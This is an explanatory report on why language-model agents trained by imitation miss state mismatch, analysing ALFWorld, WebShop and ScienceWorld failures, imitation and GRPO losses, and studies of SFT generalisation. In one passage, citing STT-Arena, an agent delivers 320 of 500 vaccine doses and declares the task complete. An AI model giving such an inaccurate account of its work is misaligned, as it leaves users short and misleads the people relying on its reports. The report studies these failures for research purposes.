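# Why Language-Model Agents Trained by Imitation Miss State Mismatch, and What Training in Self-Critique Changes

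## How a language-model agent acts and how imitation trains it

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose a series of actions, such as clicking through a website, calling a software tool or moving objects around a simulated house. After each action, the environment returns text that the model uses to choose the next one. Developers train many such agents by imitation. They record a person or a stronger program completing the task, then adjust the model until it is likely to choose the recorded action at each step. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, date the method to the late 1980s and to ALVINN, a driving system that mapped visual input directly to control commands.

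An agent trained by imitation can keep following the sequence of actions it copied after the environment has stopped matching it. It may repeat an action that has just failed, or buy an item that costs more than the user allowed. How much the training method contributes to these errors depends on what text is in the agent's input at each step and which quantity the training increases or decreases.

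### The agent loop

An episode starts with a task in plain words. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) simulates household chores in text, and one of its sample tasks is to put a clean cloth in a bathtub basin. The opening text lists the fixtures in the bathroom. The agent goes to a drawer, reads that it is closed, opens it, finds a candle and shuts it again. It goes to the countertop, where the text now lists two cloths, a soap bottle and a candle. It takes a cloth, walks to the sink, cleans the cloth, walks to the bathtub basin and puts the cloth down, and the simulator displays a win message. The agent takes nine actions in all, each a short command such as "take cloth 1 from countertop 1", and nearly every one returns a line or two of text.

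*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the loop its usual notation. At step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ from the environment. It then draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a probability distribution over actions given the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the history so far. ReAct also lets the model write "thoughts" between actions. A thought enters the context and can affect later choices, but it doesn't change the environment, so it produces no observation.

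The full context grows with every step, and developers often shorten it. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives some of its agents only the two most recent steps, in episodes that can run to 50 turns. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) uses the same history length. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to pick the better of two actions, uses prompts that contain the task, the number of steps taken so far, the last $k$ observations and actions, the current observation, and a list of actions the environment will accept.

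A short history window can omit information the agent needs, as the cloth example shows. When the agent stands at the bathtub basin, about to finish, a two-step history still includes the cleaning and the walk from the sink, but not the drawer or the countertop. If the agent had needed a few more steps to reach the basin, the history would also have lost the line confirming the cleaning, and nothing in the text would show whether the cloth was clean. The agent could still find out by using ALFWorld's commands for examining an object and listing what it carries, but this would take a step.

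### The environment state and the text

The simulator keeps a record of the facts separate from the text the agent reads. In ALFWorld, this record is a set of logical statements, such as that the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, and the microwave is closed. Opening the microwave replaces "closed" with "open". A text generator then fills in sentence templates from the record. The template for arriving at a closed container mentions only that it is closed, so the text leaves out the mug. Formally, such a setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the environment has a complete state and the agent gets only observations that depend on it.

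Liu and colleagues write $s_t$ for the text assembled from the task, the recent history and the current observation, and they call that text the state. This usage is convenient but slightly misleading, so this report uses "state" for the text on which the agent can condition its choice and "environment state" for the simulator's record.

The same description can fit different situations. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent visiting the same countertop twice, empty-handed both times. Before one of the visits, the agent had already found and moved the target object, so it had less work left to do. A summary that covers only location and inventory is identical for both visits.

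The text also gives the agent little information when an action fails. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." both for failed actions and for valid actions that change nothing. An agent gets this message whether it misnamed an object or stood in the wrong spot. The message shows that the expected change did not occur, but the agent has to infer the reason from the rest of the state, which may not contain it.

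### Three test environments and what they score

Much of the research on these agents uses ALFWorld and two other simulators, and the scores are less comparable than they look in a table of percentages.

ALFWorld has six kinds of household task: putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. Shridhar and colleagues provide 3,553 training tasks and two evaluation sets, one with 140 tasks in rooms from the training tasks with the objects rearranged, and one with 134 tasks in new rooms. Liu and colleagues allow 50 steps per episode and report the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task, with no partial credit.

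Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a mock shopping site from 1.18 million real products and collected 12,087 written requests for it. The agent types a query on the search page and clicks buttons everywhere else, until it clicks "Buy" and the episode ends. Only then does a reward arrive:

$$r = q \cdot \frac{m_a + m_o + b}{n_a + n_o + 1}$$

Here the user has asked for $n_a$ attributes and $n_o$ options, and the product the agent bought matches $m_a$ and $m_o$ of them. The term $b$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor $q$ lowers the reward when the product is the wrong kind of thing. In one example from the paper, the user asks for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rain, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The two attributes, one option (the color) and price limit make the denominator 4. A pair that meets every other requirement but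 costs 95 dollars gets a reward of 3/4.

WebShop has two summary figures, the Task Score and the Success Rate. The Task Score is the average reward times 100, so the overpriced sneakers contribute 75 points. They add nothing to the Success Rate, which counts only episodes with $r = 1$. Liu and colleagues report the Success Rate over 500 episodes. WebShop also has no equivalent of "Nothing happens." A purchase over budget goes through like any other, and the agent can avoid it only by comparing the price on the page with the request before it clicks.

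*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) turns elementary-school science into 30 interactive tasks set in ten connected locations. In one task, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It finds the fork in the kitchen, carries it to the workshop, and wires it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb. It then checks whether the bulb is on, and puts the fork in a blue box if it conducts or a green box if it does not. The simulator accepts 25 kinds of action, which combine with objects into roughly 200,000 possible commands at each step, most of them meaningless.

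Each task also has between 2 and 15 optional subgoals, such as turning on the stove, because a task this long would otherwise give almost no feedback. Meeting these subgoals raises a score that runs from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues take the agent's highest score in each of 149 episodes and average these scores on a scale of 0 to 100. An agent that reaches 70 and then repeats one useless command until the episode ends still records 70, so the average measures how far agents get but is a poor measure of what they do once they are stuck.

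### Behavioural cloning

An expert trajectory is a recorded run through one of these tasks by someone or something that can do it. Developers cut the run into pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, each with the state at one step and the action the expert took there. Behavioural cloning trains the model to make those actions probable, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

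where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $N$ for the number of pairs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, write it as a sum instead of a mean, which changes the scale and nothing else. They also note that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), imitation learning and behavioural cloning are, for language agents trained on expert trajectories, names for one procedure.

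Take the moment after the agent has cleaned the cloth at the sink. The expert's next action is to go to the bathtub basin. Suppose the model considers three actions:

| Action | Probability |
|---|---|
| go to bathtubbasin 1 (the expert's action) | 0.5 |
| put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1 | 0.4 |
| go to countertop 1 | 0.1 |

The loss for this step is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$. If training raises the probability of the expert's action to 0.8, the loss falls to $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.223$, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. If the data includes a second pair whose expert action has probability 0.9, and so a loss of 0.105, the mean loss over the two pairs before training is 0.399. The loss depends only on the probability of the expert's action, so it doesn't account for the fact that the second action in the table would fail because the agent is still at the sink.

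Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call the expert's action a "hard label". If the expert turned right at a crossroads, the training data contain "turn right", not an estimate such as 80 per cent confidence that turning right was better.

A language model normally writes its action as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than picking from a short menu. The probability of the action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so SFT raises the probability of each token in the recorded action, given the state and the tokens before it. The first WebShop agents did use a menu for clicking. Yao and colleagues trained one model to write search queries and another to score the buttons on the current page, and applied the loss above to the button that a person had clicked.

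### Where the expert trajectories come from

Liu and colleagues use training data from most of the usual sources. For WebShop, they use human demonstrations that the benchmark's makers collected from 13 trained workers. The workers shopped in an ordinary browser, while the models read a stripped-down version of the same pages, so the two did not receive quite the same observations. For ScienceWorld, they use official solutions produced by 30 hand-written programs. These programs follow one standard method per goal. For example, they always boil water on a stove, though the simulator also permits using a campfire.

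For ALFWorld, the expert is another model. Liu and colleagues recorded what an existing agent did on the training tasks, using the one released by Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. Other developers have a stronger language model generate the trajectories under instructions designed by people.

Developers usually keep only the runs that succeeded. Every pair in Liu and colleagues' data comes from a successful trajectory, and ReAct fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 trajectories that had ended in correct answers. Filtering by outcome does not remove unhelpful steps from successful runs. If the cloth walkthrough were training data, the fruitless look in the drawer would count as an expert action with the same weight as the cleaning.

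Such a dataset contains only states the expert reached. At run time, the history fills with the agent's own actions, and the resulting difference between the states in the dataset and those the agent encounters is called covariate shift.

### Learning from a checkable reward

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs rather than on recorded actions. Each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. When a program can determine the score, it is called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for mathematics problems and for instructions whose fulfilment a program can check. A fixed function gives 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, replacing the learned reward model that earlier methods needed. For an agent, the simulator can check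 the result. In ALFWorld, *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* uses a reward of 10 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, with a penalty of 0.1 for an invalid action.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, converts rewards into training weights by comparing several attempts at the same prompt. If $G$ attempts earn the rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

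$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one chore, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers it for those in the failed ones, with a limit on how much weight each update can put on a change. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the comparison doesn't raise or lower any probabilities. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains an additional network to predict the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that GRPO saves the memory this network would need, because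 it compares each attempt with the others in its group instead.

SFT and GRPO are closely related, and Shao and colleagues write both as adjustments to the log-probability of tokens. SFT applies a constant weight of 1 to text that someone else supplied. GRPO applies a weight that can be negative to text the model has just written, so it can make a specific bad output less likely. In its basic form, GRPO is poorly suited to long tasks because it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. An agent that looked in the wrong drawer and then succeeded becomes more likely to look in that drawer again. Feng and colleagues tried to fix this by also comparing actions that different attempts took from the same recurring state, and their work produced the agent whose runs serve as the ALFWorld expert.

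## What state mismatch is, and two agents that missed it

Liu and colleagues present two failed runs by agents they trained only by imitation, one doing a household chore in ALFWorld and the other shopping in WebShop.

### The cloth and the shirt

The agent's task is to clean a cloth and put it in a cabinet. It takes the cloth from a countertop at step 7 and cleans it at the sink at step 8. At step 9 it issues the command "put cloth 1 in/on cabinet 1", which fails. It then repeats the command for more than 30 steps, until the episode ends. Episodes are capped at 50 steps, so after the first failure the agent still has 41 steps to try something else.

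Liu and colleagues don't say why the command failed. The run has no "go to" command between the sink and the cabinet, so the agent may still have been at the sink. The cabinet may also have been shut. ALFWorld would print "Nothing happens." in either case.

The shopping request is for a men's shirt with particular fabric and washing instructions, for less than 50 dollars. The agent searches for "men's shirts polyester heathers" and clicks on a product. The product page lists a price of 55 dollars. The agent clicks "black", then "small", then "Buy Now". Liu and colleagues record a score of 0.

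That 0 is a little odd, since WebShop's reward gives partial credit to a shirt that fails only on price. Either the 0 is the all-or-nothing Success Rate, or the shirt also missed other parts of the request. In both cases, the agent clearly overspent.

The agent had both the price and the 50-dollar limit in its input. The task description stays in the prompt, so the limit was there at every step. Choosing a size in WebShop leads back to the same product page, which shows the price. The price may have appeared even earlier, because WebShop's results pages list prices beside the items, as an example in *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) shows. Even with a better search query, the agent would have had to check the price itself, because the search engine that Yao and colleagues built matches queries against titles, descriptions and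 options, but not prices.

Both runs look like an action script, a sequence that an agent carries out in a learned order without checking that each step's conditions hold. The order in the shopping run is search, click a product, choose options, buy. Yao and colleagues reported an even shorter script in 2022. Their agent, trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, had to find white blackout shades 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. It searched, clicked one item and bought it, for a reward of 0.2. A person with the same request opened an item, went back, changed the query to "66 x 66 blackout shades" and found a pair that earned the full reward. Imitation may not be the reason the agent's run was so short, because the average length of a run fell from 9.4 after imitation to 4.8 after reinforcement learning.

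### A definition

State mismatch is a gap between the state that the next action presupposes and the state the environment is actually in. To make this exact, let $e_t$ be the environment state at step $t$, and let $P(a)$ be the set of conditions that action $a$ relies on, either to take effect at all or to serve the user's request. There is a mismatch at step $t$ when

$$\exists\, p \in P(a_t) \ \text{such that}\ p \ \text{is false in}\ e_t$$

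For the put command, $P$ includes holding the cloth, being at the cabinet and the cabinet being open. The command failed at step 9, so at least one condition of this sort was false. For "Buy Now", $P$ includes a price below 50 dollars.

This definition leaves out what the agent believes. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, define the problem through beliefs. Their agent keeps an explicit list of facts, such as where an object is or whether something is locked, and they compare each stored value with the true one. This is a good measure when a developer has built such a list. The cloth and shirt runs have none, but one can still work out what each command required and whether the environment met that requirement.

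### Three kinds of mismatch, and how to check for them

An **ineffective action** leaves the environment unchanged because a condition it requires is not met. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes such invalid actions from action loops, in which the agent keeps choosing from a small set of actions that bring it no closer to finishing. The cloth run has an invalid action at step 9 and a loop from then on. An agent may instead carry on as though an ineffective action had worked. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose shell command fails because it lacks permission, and which then issues commands that depend on the change the failed command should have made.

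The agent can detect the mismatch by comparing the next observation with the effect its action should have had. "Nothing happens." is nearly enough to show that the action failed. If any doubt remained, the agent could list what it was carrying and find the cloth still there. To learn why the action failed, it would need to check its location or the cabinet.

A **broken constraint** is harder to spot from the environment's replies because the action succeeds. WebShop lets the agent buy a 55-dollar shirt without returning an error. The agent has to compare the values on the page with the request before taking any action it can't undo. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026), a survey, treats this comparison as a separate part of monitoring, alongside checking an action's conditions beforehand and its effects afterwards. In the shirt run, the agent needed no new observation to make this check,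 because it could already compare the 55-dollar price with the 50-dollar limit.

An **outdated plan** relies on a condition that was true when the agent made the plan but has since become false. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks around such changes. In one, the agent must deliver insulin to a clinic that is open until 17:00. After the agent has dispatched a vehicle, an emergency order cuts the clinic's hours to noon and moves the end of the delivery window to 10:00. The agent can find the new hours by calling the opening-hours tool again. If it relies on the hours it looked up earlier, the insulin will arrive too late.

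An agent can check for state mismatch by rereading the relevant facts shortly before it uses them. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives the rule that a stored result stays valid as long as none of its inputs has changed. Software that logs every read and write can apply this rule directly. An agent that sees only part of its world has to look again, and each look uses a step.

Song and Cai limit how much the agent checks by ranking the facts. A fact scores higher if it matters to the task, if the proposed action depends on it, if the agent hasn't checked it for a while, and if the agent reports being unsure of it. The agent checks the top fact only if its score passes a threshold and the agent has checks left. They also point out that an agent can often work out what it changed from its own past actions, but that this history may contain little evidence of changes that happened independently.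 More reasoning doesn't help with an independent change without a new observation.

The three kinds can occur in one episode. In another example from Hui and colleagues, an agent has to deliver 500 vaccine doses to a clinic. The warehouse's cooling fails and the agent's reservation disappears. The agent notices, finds 320 doses at a second warehouse, dispatches them and declares the task complete. It has dealt with the outdated plan but broken a constraint, because the clinic is still 180 doses short and a third warehouse had 200.

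Labels in the literature don't always match these definitions. Hui and colleagues apply the label "stale-state execution" to a run in which an agent must start irrigating a field at 07:00. The agent looks up a schedule, gets the reply that no such schedule exists, and then guesses more than 20 other identifiers. The printed run shows no sign that a schedule ever existed. If none did, the agent's assumption was wrong from the start, and its lookups were ineffective actions. The distinction affects the remedy, which here was probably to create a schedule.

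### Perceiving, acting and knowing the remedy

An agent may continue despite a mismatch for at least three reasons. It may not have perceived the mismatch, it may have perceived it but chosen the same action anyway, or it may have perceived it and tried to respond without knowing the remedy. Here, "perceived" means only that someone could recover that fact from the model by asking it about the state or reading its internal activations.

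Agents often fail to act on the facts available to them. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) pairs each decision with factual questions about the same state, which the model answers separately. If the model answers correctly but acts wrongly, it had the facts and misused them. Such misuse was the largest source of error for every strong system in the study. It included failing to combine the facts, following irrelevant cues and picking the wrong next subgoal.

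*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measures something similar for tool use: the share of cases where the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that always required an external tool, the difference was 42.58 points for qwen3-235b-instruct, which answers directly, and 1.96 for the version that reasons first. The direct version often judged correctly that it needed a tool and then didn't call one.

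An agent can also notice a mismatch and fail because it doesn't know how to fix it. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes the one failure in 30 runs by Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, on a task that involved creating directories and files. The model's Python code ran without errors, but the directory did not exist afterwards. The model noticed this, but its code printed nothing that could explain the problem, and its debugging led it to the wrong directory until it ran out of rounds.

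An agent can also settle on the wrong explanation. Hui and colleagues give the example of a flight booking that fails because a new rule requires a transit visa. The agent receives an error message that the passenger is ineligible for the route, but it retries with the passenger number in different formats, and later picks another route with the same rule.

Any of the three faults could have produced the 30-odd commands in the cloth run. The agent's next choice may not have depended on the message "Nothing happens." The agent may have been able to answer, if asked, that the cloth was not in the cabinet, while the put command was still its most probable output. Or it may have registered the failure but been unable to find a better action.

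Written reasoning would narrow this down, because a reader could check it for what *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls an "action mismatch", an action that doesn't fit the intent in the reasoning just before it. The printed cloth run contains only commands, so it has no reasoning to check.

Another approach is to change one step and rerun the rest, as *CausalFlow* (2026) and *DoVer* (2025) do. Someone could replace step 10 with "go to cabinet 1" and let the agent continue. If it then put the cloth away, it had probably failed because it was in the wrong place. The test would not show whether the agent had registered the failure. *DoVer* also warns that many failures have more than one workable repair, so a successful repair doesn't identify the cause.

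Asking the agent questions at step 10 would give a better idea of what it perceived, but some uncertainty would remain. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents in simple grid worlds by asking them about the state and reading their internal representations. It concludes that some failures come from how agents turn available information into action, but that its measurements alone do not identify the cause of each failure.

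People reading the logs disagree too. Wang and colleagues had annotators label the causes of failure in 40 runs, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that even finding the decisive step can be difficult. In the cloth run, it could be step 9, when the command first failed, or step 10, when the agent first had evidence of the failure and repeated the command anyway.

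### Hard cases

Repeating an action isn't a reliable sign of mismatch, because repetition is sometimes sensible. Suppose a request to a server times out. Sending it again assumes that the server may answer this time, which is often true, so the retry can be reasonable. It may also assume that the first request didn't go through. If the request was a payment, the agent should check that assumption before retrying, to avoid paying twice.

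Wang and colleagues describe a physical version of this case, in which a robot's gripper fails at random and drops a block. Trying again is the right response, but the robot keeps failing because it doesn't check again where things are after the drop.

Failed attempts are a normal part of competent behaviour. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded 144 runs by people working out unfamiliar games. The players made 1,002 unsuccessful attempts at a goal or subgoal and recovered from 916 of them. For example, one participant clicked just outside a control, saw no effect, and adjusted the position of the click. In 119 successful runs, language models made 822 unsuccessful attempts and recovered from 728, though counting only successful runs makes the models look better than they would across all their runs.

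Polling a slow server looks even more like the cloth loop. The agent asks whether a job has finished, reads "pending", and asks again. A loop rate would include this, since it counts runs where an agent repeats an earlier call and gets the same observation. But the call presupposes only that the job may have finished since the last call, and the server keeps working between calls. ALFWorld's record changes only when the agent acts, so a put command that failed at step 9 will fail again at step 10. Polling becomes a mismatch if the server reports that the job has failed and the agent keeps waiting for it to finish.

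A user might mention the 50-dollar limit halfway through a conversation, and the message might be gone from the agent's input by the time it buys. The purchase is still a mismatch, because the definition depends on the real price and the real request, but the agent could not have found it by reading its input more carefully. The fault lies with whoever designed the memory. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about lost constraints, and they suggest tracking constraints explicitly rather than adding more training examples of planning. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* works out the correct action only from what the agent could see, so information missing from the input doesn't count against the agent. Missing information doesn't excuse the shirt agent, because its limit never left the prompt.

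Finally, an agent may repeat an action because nothing better is available. Anyone with access to the simulator's full record can test for this. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) runs a planning program on ALFWorld's complete state to find the number of steps $L$ still needed to finish. The task is solvable if

$$L \le T - t$$

where $T$ is the cap on steps and $t$ is the number already used. For the cloth run after step 9, $T - t = 41$. If the trouble was the agent's location, a closed cabinet or both, then walking over, opening the cabinet and putting the cloth inside would take three steps at most. The agent very likely had something better to do.

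When a task really has become impossible, the repeated command is still a mismatch, but it doesn't lower the agent's ALFWorld score, because stopping early earns no credit. Other settings do reward a better response. For example, STT-Arena includes 30 impossible tasks, which an agent passes by recognising that it can't finish and telling the user.

### What two chosen runs can establish

Liu and colleagues picked these runs as illustrations. The runs show that an agent trained by imitation can repeat a failed command until time runs out, and can buy something over the user's budget.

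Two examples can't show how often this happens, and Liu and colleagues don't publish a count of loops. The imitation-trained agent completed 120 of the 140 ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms (85.71 per cent), so at most 20 episodes can have ended like the cloth run. In WebShop it succeeded 28 per cent of the time, but that rate doesn't show how many of the failures involved the price.

The older WebShop results are a rough guide. The imitation-trained agent that Yao and colleagues tested in 2022 stayed within the price limit in 84 per cent of episodes, but matched only about 45 per cent of the options users had asked for. Overspending was a problem for that much weaker model, but missing the requested options was a bigger one.

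The cause of the cloth loop is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues attribute it to training data in which the agent never saw a failure. The run fits this explanation, but it would fit others equally well. A proper test would at least put the same model, before its imitation training, into the same situation at step 10 to see whether it also repeats the command. Liu and colleagues also show a run in which an agent with additional training recovers after failing to put down a spoon, but that run can't serve as the control because its object, destination and history are different.

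## What the imitation loss leaves untaught

When Liu and colleagues blame the cloth loop on training without failures, they rely on a more general argument about imitation. Zhang and colleagues state the core of it: an agent trained on expert pairs never observes what other actions would have led to, which limits its ability to recover from errors. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The imitation loss scores only the expert's action, and only in states the expert reached.
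2. Successful demonstrations contain few failed actions and few broken constraints.
3. A policy that never checks the state can therefore fit the demonstrations almost as well as one that does.
4. So training gives the model little reason to learn the check.

On this view, the training data rarely pair a state where the usual next action is correct with a similar state where it is wrong.

### Actions the expert did not take

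Premise 1 follows from the formula for the loss, which includes only the expert's action. But probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of the expert's action lowers the probability of at least one other action. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that imitation provides "no signal about the relative quality of different actions".

Suppose the model gives each action $a$ a score $z_a$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. One training update then moves each score in proportion to

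$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_a} = \begin{cases} 1 - \pi_\theta(a \mid s) & \text{if } a \text{ is the expert's action} \\ -\pi_\theta(a \mid s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the earlier example with the clean cloth at the sink, the model gave a probability of 0.5 to walking to the bathtub basin (the expert's action), 0.4 to putting the cloth down straight away, and 0.1 to going to the countertop. The update changes the three scores by +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, times the learning rate. The put command would fail, but its score falls the most only because the model had rated it likely. If the put command worked and the walk to the countertop were impossible, the updates would be the same. The same formula applies to each token when the model writes its action as text.

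The imitation loss carries the information that the expert's action was better than every other action in that state, but it doesn't distinguish among harmless detours, actions that fail, and actions that spend the user's money. This hardly matters while the agent stays in states like the expert's, because there it only needs to know the best action. It matters more once a mistake has led the agent to a state with no recorded expert action, and such mistakes can compound.

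### How often demonstrations contain failure

Premise 2 is about particular datasets, and someone could check it by counting. Liu and colleagues train on 10,240 state-action pairs for ALFWorld, 3,071 for WebShop and 10,240 for ScienceWorld. The ScienceWorld pairs come from programs, so they probably contain few failures. The WebShop pairs come from people, and people do turn back, as the shopper looking for blackout shades did.

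The ALFWorld pairs are the relevant ones for the cloth loop. They come from a trained expert agent's successful runs, which may include failed commands, and Liu and colleagues don't describe filtering these out. Their statement that the imitation-trained model had "never seen failure states" is therefore an assumption. It could easily be tested by searching the pairs for "Nothing happens." and reading what the expert did next.

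A dataset with some failed actions could be better or worse than one without any, depending largely on what the expert did after each failure. A failed put command followed by "go to cabinet 1" demonstrates recovery, but one followed by the same put command trains the model to repeat itself. Filtering runs by outcome keeps this second example as long as the run ends well.

Filtering by outcome also removes fewer price checks than one might expect. A shopper who leaves the page of a 55-dollar shirt and buys one for 45 dollars can still earn the full reward, so the step back stays in the data. That step is lost if the developer trims detours or generates the shortest solution with a program. It is also absent if the shopper compares prices on the results page and never opens the expensive shirt. The record then contains the shopper's choice of product but not the reason for it.

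### What ignoring the price costs

Premise 3 depends on how much the loss increases when a policy skips a check. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the size of this increase.

An expert makes 1,000 purchase decisions. On 980 pages the price is within the budget and the expert buys. On the other 20 it is too high and the expert turns back. Nothing else affects the decision. A policy that compares the price with the budget can predict every decision and reach a loss of zero. A policy that ignores the price can do no better than give "buy" a probability of 0.98 on every page, for an average loss of

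$$-0.98 \ln 0.98 - 0.02 \ln 0.02 \approx 0.098$$

nats per decision, a nat being the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. If purchases make up one step in five, this adds only 0.02 to the average loss per step. If the developer removes the 20 retreats as unhelpful detours, ignoring the price costs nothing at all.

When the agent shops for itself, its search queries are worse than the expert's, and 30 per cent of the pages it reaches are over budget. It buys on 98 per cent of those too, so it makes a wrong purchase on about 29 per cent of all pages.

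The "almost" in premise 3 allows for an exception, though. About 80 per cent of the price-blind policy's loss comes from the 20 pages where the expert turned back, and any feature that separates those pages from the rest would lower it. Gradient descent may well find one. The feature could be the comparison between price and budget, which a pretrained language model can already make when asked. It could also be something useless, such as the brand names on those pages, since 20 examples are easy to memorise. The argument is strongest when the data contain no examples of the expert turning back, and each such example weakens it.

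### An experiment where ignoring the prompt was free

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, using 3,981 expert moves from a search program. Every training prompt named the moves up, down, left and right, so a model could ignore that part of the prompt without increasing its imitation loss. The test prompts gave the moves new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down, and explained them.

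Lin and colleagues' Qwen model solved 98 per cent of puzzles with the old command names and none with the new ones. They then built a version where the prompt gave the new names but the game accepted only the old ones, and the model solved 93 per cent of those puzzles. It was still playing competently, but it used the old commands despite the line in the prompt that defined the new ones.

Next they replaced the four names with random words in every training example and kept the loss the same. The retrained model solved 84 to 92 per cent of puzzles with names that weren't in its training data, 91 per cent of those with the standard names, and none of those in the trick version. Results with a Llama model were similar.

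This supports premises 3 and 4 for information that never varies in training. The problem looks worse than premise 4 suggests, because imitation can apparently remove a check that the model was already making. Early in training, the models mostly used the new names when the prompt asked for them, but they lost this ability with further training.

The parallel with the shirt isn't exact. Sokoban models still read the board, which changed from puzzle to puzzle and determined the right move. A price in WebShop is an intermediate case because it varies from page to page but may rarely change what the expert does.

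### The case for blaming the data

A defender of imitation can accept all this and still blame the dataset. In the price example, suppose the expert had turned back on 300 pages out of 1,000, the same share that the agent will meet. Ignoring the price would then add 0.61 nats per decision to the loss, six times as much as before, with the same loss function. Maximum likelihood already lowers the probability of "buy" on each of those pages. Developers who want an agent that checks prices and recovers from failed commands can demonstrate both often enough that learning them noticeably reduces the loss.

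There is decent evidence that demonstrations can teach a procedure of this kind. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on long written solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. The solutions included backtracking and checking. This training raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score from 14.7 to 41.7 per cent on a mathematics competition and from 44.1 to 53.0 per cent on graduate-level science questions. Training it instead on varied mathematics solutions with the thinking removed raised the scores only to 17.0 and 48.3 per cent. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned the procedures and not just the arithmetic.

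Training on the same Countdown data raised InternLM2.5-20B's competition score only from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent, so demonstrations of checking don't work equally well on every model. Training time also matters. Scores outside mathematics often fell at first and rose above the original model's only later in an eight-epoch run, so a developer who stops after one epoch could wrongly conclude that SFT had failed to generalise.

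### The case for blaming the objective

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then continued from the same checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), using equal computation. One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10; in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other was street navigation, with compass directions in training and left and right in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time.

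| Test under the changed rule | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The card scores are percentages of games solved, and the navigation scores are percentages of individual steps that were correct. SFT lowered all four scores. The drop from 80.8 to 1.3 looks a lot like the result with the renamed Sokoban moves, because the training rule never varied here either.

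Chu and colleagues did try different data, training on card games in which the prompt contained earlier wrong answers and the verifier's messages about them. Performance under the changed rule still fell, and they concluded that SFT itself causes the memorisation, whatever the data. This result is the most direct challenge to the data explanation, because adding failures to the demonstrations did not help.

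But they added the wrong contrast for the test they ran. Face cards still counted as 10 throughout training, so a model that assumed this rule could fit the data as well as one that read it. The test also didn't measure whether the model got better at recovering from a wrong answer, which an agent in the cloth run would need to do.

When Lin and colleagues varied the card rule in training, their Llama model went from 0 to 64 and 72 per cent on two new rules that counted face cards as 5 or 7. On the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, it scored only 6 per cent. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations raised that score to 89 per cent, compared with 76 for RL. Written reasoning without varied rules reached 86. Varying the rules taught the model to read the rule in the prompt, but not to do sums with larger numbers. A developer who adds price retreats to the data shouldn't expect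 them to teach the agent to check its location.

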